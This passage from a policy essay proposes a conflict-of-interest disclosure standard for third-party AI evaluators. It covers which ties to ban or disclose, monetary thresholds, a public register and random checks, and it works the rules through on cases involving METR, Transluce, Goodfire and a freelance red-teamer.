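A guaranteed income would not remove the pressure on an evaluator to protect its future access. Auditors in other industries face similar pressure, but Brundage and colleagues point out that those industries have compulsory audits, standard contracts and regulators to limit it.

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). That removes a cost but gives no particular evaluator the right to return. A fixed appointment of several years would give an evaluator more security, provided that someone other than the developer decided whether the evaluator's conduct justified ending it early.

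Disclosure can help here if it covers the evaluator's dismissal. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it accepts that account. If AI developers had to do the same, they could not quietly drop an evaluator after a harsh report. An evaluator that was never invited back would be harder to protect, because there would be no dismissal to disclose. Renewal dates in the original contract would solve that, because the developer would then have to explain a decision not to renew.

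Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. The auditor could report that it was unable to confirm a safety claim, so the developer would lose something by refusing. Developers have real secrets to protect, so an arbitrator would sometimes have to decide whether the reason was good enough.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to embed more than one evaluator and to let them publish their disagreements. It is harder for a developer to dismiss one of four evaluators as unreasonable when the other three can confirm its findings. But if all four depend on the same developer for their next invitation, they may all soften their reports.

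### Which conflicts to ban and which to disclose

A ban is best for ties that reward one finding over another and that evaluators can give up and still do the work. Payment that depends on the result is the clearest case. The people who write the conclusions should not own shares in the developer, and neither the developer nor a rival should control the evaluator. The ban should also cover selling the developer other services on a large scale, since such sales tied Andersen to Enron. Anyone discussing a job with a developer should leave the evaluation while the talks last, because disclosing the talks does not make the job less attractive.

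Brundage and colleagues would apply the ban on holding shares only to lead auditors and let other contributors keep theirs if they disclose them, because so many experts hold equity. That is a reasonable compromise while the field is small, as long as the shareholders answer only narrow technical questions and somebody else judges the answers.

Disclosure is enough for weaker ties and for ties that bring useful knowledge. A job that an evaluator left years ago, a small fee for finished work or a modest gift from a developer's employee gives readers a reason for some caution. Banning all of these would exclude many capable people from the field and remove little bias. Free computing power for the test itself also needs only a sentence of disclosure, but large subsidies for other research should be limited.

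Neither a ban nor a disclosure statement removes a developer's power to choose, pay and replace its evaluator. Someone has to do these things, so the remedy is to give the job to a body that gains nothing from a favourable report. Until a law or binding agreement requires this, evaluators can at least publish who selected them, who paid them and who can end their access.

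## A disclosure standard for AI evaluators, worked through on cases

Readers need to know who chose an evaluator, who paid it and who can dismiss it. A full disclosure standard would also cover the evaluator's staff, donors and investors, and would have someone check the disclosures. Medical editors, heart specialists and lawmakers have already written rules for most of this, so AI evaluators could borrow much of the wording.

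The table below outlines such a standard. "Well supported" means there is evidence from other professions, since AI evaluation has produced almost none. "Judgement" means a requirement of this kind seems necessary, but nobody has tested the details.

| Part | What it would require | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of ties | Eight kinds of tie, with examples | Well supported: vague terms confused honest researchers |
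| Thresholds | Separate ones for people and organisations | Judgement, except for shares |
| Look-back period | 48 months, plus pending job offers | Judgement on the length |
| Donors' stakes | Large donors say whether they own shares in a developer | Judgement |
| Form and register | One machine-readable form, on which "none" is a required answer | Well supported |
| Developers' list | A matching record of payments, free tokens, jobs and stakes | Well supported for finding omissions, less so for preventing them |
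| Random checks | A fifth of forms each year | Well supported alongside other reforms; the fraction is judgement |
| Sanctions | Light for corrected mistakes, heavy for lies | Partly supported |
| Advice line | Written answers that people can rely on | Judgement |
| Contract terms | No enforceable clause may hide a tie | Partly supported, chiefly by the FrontierMath case |
| Bars | Five ties that exclude someone from all or part of the work | Partly supported |

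### Which ties to report

Evaluators would report eight kinds of tie:

1. Employment by a developer, or any work on the model under test.
2. Job offers, and talks about a particular post. For an organisation, an approach from a possible buyer.
3. Shares, options and similar holdings in a developer, except through diversified funds.
4. Consulting fees, travel and free goods from a developer, including tokens.
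5. Donations from developers, their current or former staff, and their large shareholders.
6. Investors in the evaluator that are developers or own a large stake in one.
7. A partner, parent, child, sibling or relative in the same household who works for a developer or owns shares in it.
8. The terms of the work: who chose the evaluator, who can edit or block the report, and who decides whether to renew the contract.

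Ties to a developer's direct competitors, or to any organisation governed by the same people as the developer, would also count. Transluce already treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI for this purpose.

Medical journals have long asked authors to disclose ties to competitors. ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, a neurology journal's version of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) form, gives the example of an article about high blood pressure, whose author should declare ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, even if the article never mentions the drugs. Some journals' lists are longer than the one above. PJCM's *Financial Disclosure* includes royalties, patents and payment for expert testimony, which matter less in AI evaluation than free tokens and discussions about a job.

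The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) prefers too much disclosure to too little. Its *Disclosure Form* covers "financial and non-financial relationships and activities" and advises anyone in doubt to list them. That works for journals, which rarely punish omissions. Where omissions carry penalties, an open-ended duty to disclose puts honest people at risk. Gang Chen was arrested over affiliations that, according to Energy Department officials, their department's form had not required him to list.

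A closed list removes that risk but will miss some ties. The form could include an optional box for anything else, with no penalty for leaving it empty. METR's statement about its staff's friendships would fit there. If people kept mentioning the same kind of tie, whoever runs the standard could add it to next year's list. Until then, an evaluator could deliberately leave out such a tie, but that seems less harmful than punishing people who misread a vague rule.

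### How much, and how far back

Individuals would report any payment for the evaluation itself. The ICMJE form, as ACNR reproduces it, likewise covers "all support for the work reported in this manuscript without time limit". They would report other fees and gifts once these totaled $5,000 across all developers in any 12 months. American universities found little when their threshold fell from $10,000 to $5,000, so a lower figure would probably add many forms but reveal few serious conflicts.

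An evaluator who sends a fee to charity would still have to disclose it. AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025), the rules for panels that write American heart treatment guidelines, requires members to report such fees because they still chose where the money went.

Evaluators would disclose shares of any value. Many American institutions wrongly applied the Public Health Service's threshold for public companies to private ones. Having no threshold would prevent that mistake and spare evaluators from valuing private shares that nobody trades.

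Organisations need different thresholds from individuals, because $5,000 is a large gift to a freelance tester and a trivial one to METR. They would report any money or free tokens they received directly from a developer. They would report donations once a single donor, or all the donors linked to one developer, supplied 5 per cent of a year's revenue or $250,000, whichever was lower. Both figures were designed for other uses. The heart panels' rules treat a tie as significant when it supplies 5 per cent of a person's income, and American universities must report foreign gifts once they reach $250,000.

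The threshold should apply to the combined contributions of linked donors. If 40 employees of one developer each supplied 0.8 per cent of an evaluator's revenue, none would reach the threshold alone, but together they would supply 32 per cent.

The evaluator would ask each donor above the threshold whether they held shares in a developer, and publish "yes", "no" or "declined to answer". If a donor was a charity or fund, the evaluator would also ask who had supplied the money. Going back one step would not reveal every source, since grants can pass through three or four organisations, but an evaluator would struggle to investigate people it has never dealt with.

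The standard would cover the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman quotes the journal *PNAS*, which counts interests that "occurred within the 48 months prior to manuscript submission". The ICMJE form covers 36 months, and the heart panels' rules cover only six. These periods differ partly because *PNAS* is deciding what readers should know, while the heart associations are deciding who may vote. Disclosure can reasonably cover a longer period than exclusion because it places little burden on the expert. Evaluators could therefore report jobs from the past 48 months but face restrictions only for those in the past 12. Both periods are judgement calls, since nobody has measured how quickly loyalty to a former employer fades. The standard would set no time limit for work on the model under test.

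Until publication, evaluators would have to report job discussions within three working days of the first conversation about a particular post. The AHA/ACC rules are stricter in one respect, because they bar panel members from taking on any new relevant tie before the guideline is published.

### One form and two records

Each entry would give the names of both parties, the kind of tie, its dates, its value within a range, and what the evaluator had done about it. The American College of Cardiology already runs a similar public register, which shows a doctor's role at each company, the medical subject, and whether the payment was above or below $5,000. Empty categories are marked "No disclosures on record", so readers can see that nothing is missing from the page. Organisations would need more ranges, since $6,000 and $6 million would otherwise look the same.

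The evaluator could include the form in the model or system card that the developer already publishes, rather than publishing it separately, and send the same data to the register. *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests using these cards to report how an evaluation was done, and offers a template that draws on 28 earlier works.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, warns that reporting templates must stay flexible. That is good advice for describing methods, which vary a great deal. Funding and affiliations vary much less, and a computer can compare entries only if everyone fills in the same fields.

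A public register could also reveal secrets about unreleased models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its staff use codenames for non-public models and restrict who knows which developer they are working with. It also warns them not to confirm that they lack access to something, because outsiders could work out by elimination what they do have access to. Evaluators should file entries about unreleased models privately with the register's staff, who would publish them when the evaluation or the model came out, or after a year if neither did. The register should not show how many private entries it holds.

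Developers would file a matching list of the evaluators they had paid, given tokens to, employed, invested in or offered jobs. They would value tokens at the price they charge customers.

Comparing the two lists would expose omissions and give a rough estimate of how many ties were missing from both. Suppose evaluators report 80 ties, developers report 90, and 60 appear on both lists. The evaluators have reported 60 of the developers' 90, or two-thirds. If they also reported two-thirds of all other ties, their 80 are two-thirds of the total, which is about 120. The two lists together contain 110, so about ten ties are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because a tie that both sides want to hide will be missing from both lists. Staff donations and friendships would mostly be missing too, because developers have no record of them.

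The register's staff should compare the lists before an evaluation is published. American surgeons failed to declare payments that anyone could look up, so a public record is not enough by itself. The AHA/ACC rules require staff to search the federal payments database when a panel forms and every six months until publication. Panel members must dispute any mistakes in the database themselves.

### Checks, corrections and advice

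The register's staff would check a random fifth of forms each year against contracts, share statements and public sources, which would be 60 forms if 300 people filed. Someone who filed every year for four years would have a 59 per cent chance of being checked at least once. Engineers in Gujarat repeated the same proportion of readings, and checking worked there as part of a wider reform.

Penalties would depend on who found the omission and whether it was deliberate:

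- An evaluator who corrects a mistake before anyone raises it faces no penalty, and the register shows the date of the correction.
- If a check finds the mistake, the evaluator has 30 days to correct or dispute it. A first offence leads only to a note on the affected evaluation.
- After a second omission or a missed deadline, the person may not decide an evaluation's conclusions for a year.
- A proven lie leads to exclusion for five years, and another group reviews the person's recent evaluations.

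Research on deterrence supports likely, modest penalties over rare, severe ones, but the specific penalty periods are a matter of judgement. The AHA/ACC rules are harsher and treat late or missing disclosures as "grounds for removal from the writing committee", but heart specialists are easier to replace than AI evaluators.

People who hide a tie on purpose could wait to see whether anyone noticed, but with random checks and the developer's list, they would be unlikely to escape detection repeatedly. The accused should see the evidence and be able to appeal to someone outside the register. Many scientists in NIH's investigations had to rely on an employer that wanted to keep the agency happy.

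An advice line would answer questions in writing within a week. Anyone who gave the full facts and followed the answer would not be penalized, and the line would publish its answers without names. If a researcher asked about $2,000 in tokens won at a developer's programming contest, others could learn from the published answer that such a prize fell below the threshold. Members of the heart panels can already consult the chair, an adviser or a compliance manager about a tie they are unsure about or considering. The complaints from American universities show that people need consistent answers, but no study shows that an advice line improves compliance.

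### Contract terms and bars

Under this standard, no contract could stop an evaluator from naming its funder or stating who could edit the report once the evaluation was public. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would let companies redact findings only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These reasons would rarely apply to a funder's name.

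A private standard cannot void a contract, but a developer that adopts it can promise not to enforce clauses that hide who paid for an AI evaluation. In 2022 Congress passed the Speak Out Act, which stops courts from enforcing certain non-disclosure clauses in sexual harassment and assault cases if the parties signed them before the dispute arose. Legislators could pass a similar law for clauses that hide who funded an evaluation.

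Five ties would keep an evaluator out of all or part of the work:

1. Pay that depends on the result excludes the evaluator.
2. So does control by the developer or a rival. A board seat, a veto or 20 per cent of the votes would count as control.
3. So does selling the developer other services on a large scale.
4. A person in job talks with the developer leaves the evaluation until the talks end.
5. A person who owns shares in the developer or a rival, or who worked for the developer in the past 12 months, may advise but may not decide the conclusions.

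The 20 per cent figure comes from American accounting rules, which normally presume that an investor with that share of the votes has significant influence over a company. Using the figure as a test of control is a matter of judgement.

The last restriction is modeled on the heart associations' rules for guideline panels. Panel members with a relevant tie can join the debate, but they cannot "vote on recommendations to which the relationship applies". Members vote confidentially in writing, and the finished guideline lists who was recused from which section. More than half of the panel must have no relevant ties. AI evaluators could likewise list the people who approved an evaluation's conclusions and require that most of them have no relevant ties.

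Someone who sells their public shares is free of the AHA/ACC restriction immediately, without a six-month wait. AI evaluators should have the same option, because disclosure seems to work best when people can give up the tie they disclose. But former employees may be unable to sell private shares, in which case they would have to stay in an advisory role.

The 12-month period comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which disqualifies an audit firm if one of the client's top executives worked for the firm and "participated in any capacity in the audit" in the previous year. Copying that rule exactly would be dangerous in such a small field, because a developer could get rid of a critical evaluator by hiring one of its staff. When an evaluator's employee joins the developer, it would be safer to have a colleague recheck that person's recent work and let the evaluator continue. The 12-month bar would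 apply to people moving from the developer to the evaluator.

According to Bak-Coleman, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI eight months before METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure". The standard would have let him do that work but not decide the report's conclusions about OpenAI.

### What the register would show in four cases

The first three cases are real, and the fourth is a hypothetical freelance chemist.

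| Field | Job talks | Staff donations | Rival's stake | Red-teamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A member of METR's team | Transluce | Goodfire | A freelance chemist |
| Other party | Anthropic | Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer |
| Tie | Talks about a job | Unrestricted donations | Shares | Fee for 30 hours of testing |
| Dates | Start and end of the talks | 2025, updated with each report | April 2025 until any sale | Dates of the work |
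| Value | None needed | 32% and 6% of revenue | Percentage of shares and votes, and any board seat | Under $5,000 |
| Terms of the work | Anthropic may redact non-public information | Terms of the particular evaluation | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | The chemist may not publish findings |

### An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

Under the standard, the evaluator on METR's autumn assessment who was in job talks with Anthropic would have told METR about the talks within three days and left the project. A colleague would then have reviewed the judgement calls the evaluator had made since the talks began. METR had only about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff on the assessment, so losing one full-time member would have removed about 40 per cent of the effort. METR might have had to delay the report or narrow its scope.

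If the evaluator left promptly and someone rechecked the work, readers would have almost no reason to discount the findings. If the evaluator stayed, readers should be most cautious about judgements that favour Anthropic and depend on redacted evidence. They need to discount a calculation much less if outsiders can repeat it. The talks are not evidence that the evaluator did anything wrong, because an honest person looking for work would disclose the same thing.

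### A nonprofit with a third of its revenue from one developer's staff

Nobody at Transluce can avoid this conflict by leaving a project, because everyone's salary depends on the same income. A ban would be too harsh, since Transluce would struggle to replace the money quickly. A better rule would require a second evaluator without similar funding to review any conclusion about Anthropic before publication.

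Accountants have a similar remedy in their international code of ethics. If a listed client supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running, an accountant from outside the firm must review the audit before the firm issues it. An AI standard could use the same percentage for donations linked to one developer. Transluce's donations from Anthropic employees, at 32 per cent, are well above that threshold, and those from OpenAI employees, at 6 per cent, are below it. These figures would change somewhat if Transluce also had to count donations from former employees and other large shareholders.

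A reader should be cautious about a Transluce report that clears an Anthropic model until the second evaluator agrees. A report that criticises Anthropic deserves more trust, because Transluce would have published it despite the risk to its income. For Transluce's work at OpenAI, the larger source of money is a reason to look closely at harsh findings and the smaller one at favourable findings, but neither is a reason to ignore the report.

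### An assessor part-owned by a rival

If Anthropic has a board seat, a veto or a fifth of the votes at Goodfire, the standard would bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI for the public. A smaller stake would require only disclosure. In either case, Goodfire could still advise OpenAI's researchers if OpenAI were willing to share its work with a company that a competitor partly owns.

Goodfire would make a second entry for OpenAI's reported attempt to buy it. Goodfire might be tempted to judge OpenAI harshly to please Anthropic, which owns a stake in it, or leniently to attract OpenAI as a buyer. Readers should not assume that these temptations cancel out, and should give more weight to findings that METR, Apollo Research or Transluce can confirm. Because Goodfire mostly does consulting, its not reporting a danger would not mean that OpenAI's models were safe.

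### A freelance red-teamer under a non-disclosure agreement

The chemist would earn $3,000 for 30 hours at $100 an hour. The developer knows the amount and the dates, so it could fill in the form and leave the chemist to check it. The chemist would report the fee with this evaluation because payment for the work itself must be disclosed whatever the amount. If the chemist later assessed a rival's model, they would not have to report this fee because it is below the $5,000 threshold.

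The agreement could still stop the chemist from publishing a dangerous recipe or an unfixed flaw, but not from disclosing the fee after the model's release or stating that the developer decides what to publish.

Readers should care more about the restriction than about the money. The chemist would be silent whether the model was safe or dangerous, so the silence is not evidence either way. If a system card lists 50 outside experts who all signed such agreements, readers learn that 50 people tested the model but not what any of them thought of it. They would learn more if the developer let the experts write even one paragraph of their own.

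### The burden on small groups

Suppose an evaluator has 25 staff. Each spends an hour a year on a general form, and six people spend 15 minutes on each of ten evaluations. One employee spends a day a month on donors and the register. The total is about 136 hours a year, or roughly 7 per cent of a full-time job. These figures are guesses, and the first year would take longer, but most small groups could probably manage the work.

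A shared form might save some evaluators time by replacing separate forms for AEF-1, each developer and each government. Shorter forms for less important work would also help. ISED Canada suggests that disclosure be "proportionate to the potential impact and risk profile of the system". A student who tests a customer service chatbot, for example, should not have to investigate donors.

### The small pool of experts

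Strict exclusions would do more damage than disclosure paperwork, because so few people can evaluate frontier models. The standard therefore lets people with past jobs or shares contribute their knowledge and excludes them only from the final judgement. The people who make that judgement can come from a wider pool. Under the AHA/ACC rules, the chair of a heart guideline panel "does not need to have expertise in the topic" and mainly manages the group and brings it to agreement. A statistician or an experienced accident investigator could do the same for an AI evaluation, with specialists to explain the tests.

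Second opinions are harder to arrange in a small field. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. Readers who treat the two groups' reports on OpenAI as separate opinions should know about the connection, although it does not mean the groups will agree. Under a 2020 version of the PNAS policy, academy members choosing a paper's reviewers were to pick people who had not collaborated with its authors in the past 48 months. AI evaluation probably has too few experts for such a rule. The second evaluator could instead list its ties to the first.

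### Privacy

A public register would expose private details about people, including some relatives who never agreed to take part. It should therefore show "a sibling works at Google" without naming the sibling. It should give ranges instead of exact sums, and list job talks by role so that an unsuccessful application isn't publicly tied to someone for years. Red-teamers who work on weapons or organised crime could be listed under a number. Register staff would know the names, and would remove each tie after the 48 months had passed.

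ISED Canada recommends a similar division for sensitive test results, with one version for the public and a fuller one for trusted bodies such as governments. Using numbered entries instead of names offers protection, but it also prevents outsiders from searching by name, which is how they found several of the ties described in earlier sections. The random checks would have to make up for this lost scrutiny.

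Evaluators would also have to ask relatives about their finances, and some relatives might refuse to answer. Requiring evaluators to report only what they know would be fair.

### Smears against critics

A developer could search the register for a small donation or an old job and use it to discredit a critic. Critics should still have to disclose, because someone who has taken a rival's money may be unfair.

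Several features of the standard would limit the harm. The register would cover people who carry out evaluations, not journalists or other commentators on AI. Friendly evaluators would have to disclose the same things as hostile ones, so a developer that attacked a critic's $6,000 fee would invite questions about what it had paid its supporters. Staff would choose whom to check by lottery, so a company could not trigger repeated investigations by filing complaints. Strong evidence of a lie would still justify a separate inquiry.

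Neutral wording would help a little. The heart associations use the phrase "relationships with industry" to avoid implying that every tie creates bias, and ACNR tells authors that disclosure "does not necessarily indicate a bias". But readers often misjudge disclosures, and a hostile headline would reach more people than a careful note. Some potential critics may decide not to evaluate models.

### Who could run the standard

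The AI Evaluator Forum could adopt the list, the form and the bars by revising AEF-1. It should not run the checks, because its members would be judging themselves and their competitors. A university or a professional body outside AI would be better suited to run them, as long as it published its own ties to developers.

Developers could make the standard effective quickly by requiring the form from everyone they give access to and publishing their own lists. There are only about five frontier developers, so a few signatures would cover most of the field. But any of them could withdraw after an embarrassing discovery, and those with the most to hide might never join.

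The network of government AI institutes could keep the register instead. The Canadian guide, part of a series by the network's members, already recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Some of these institutes evaluate models themselves and depend on developers' cooperation, so they would need outsiders to check their own entries.

Only a law could reliably void secrecy clauses, fine companies for false entries and force developers to file the matching list. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would already hold much of the information. In Europe the AI Office could recommend the form to developers that follow the Code of Practice, though a binding duty on evaluators would probably need new legislation.

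Legislators could add these duties to many existing bills. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys US state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. The same group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". One example would be a law that made evaluators reveal every small fee but let developers keep their own lists secret.

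A voluntary register with a two-year trial would be a sensible start. The people running it could count how many ties each list missed, how often the advice line received the same question, and how many evaluators left the field. They could then adjust the thresholds and periods that are now set by judgement before any legislature fixed them in law.
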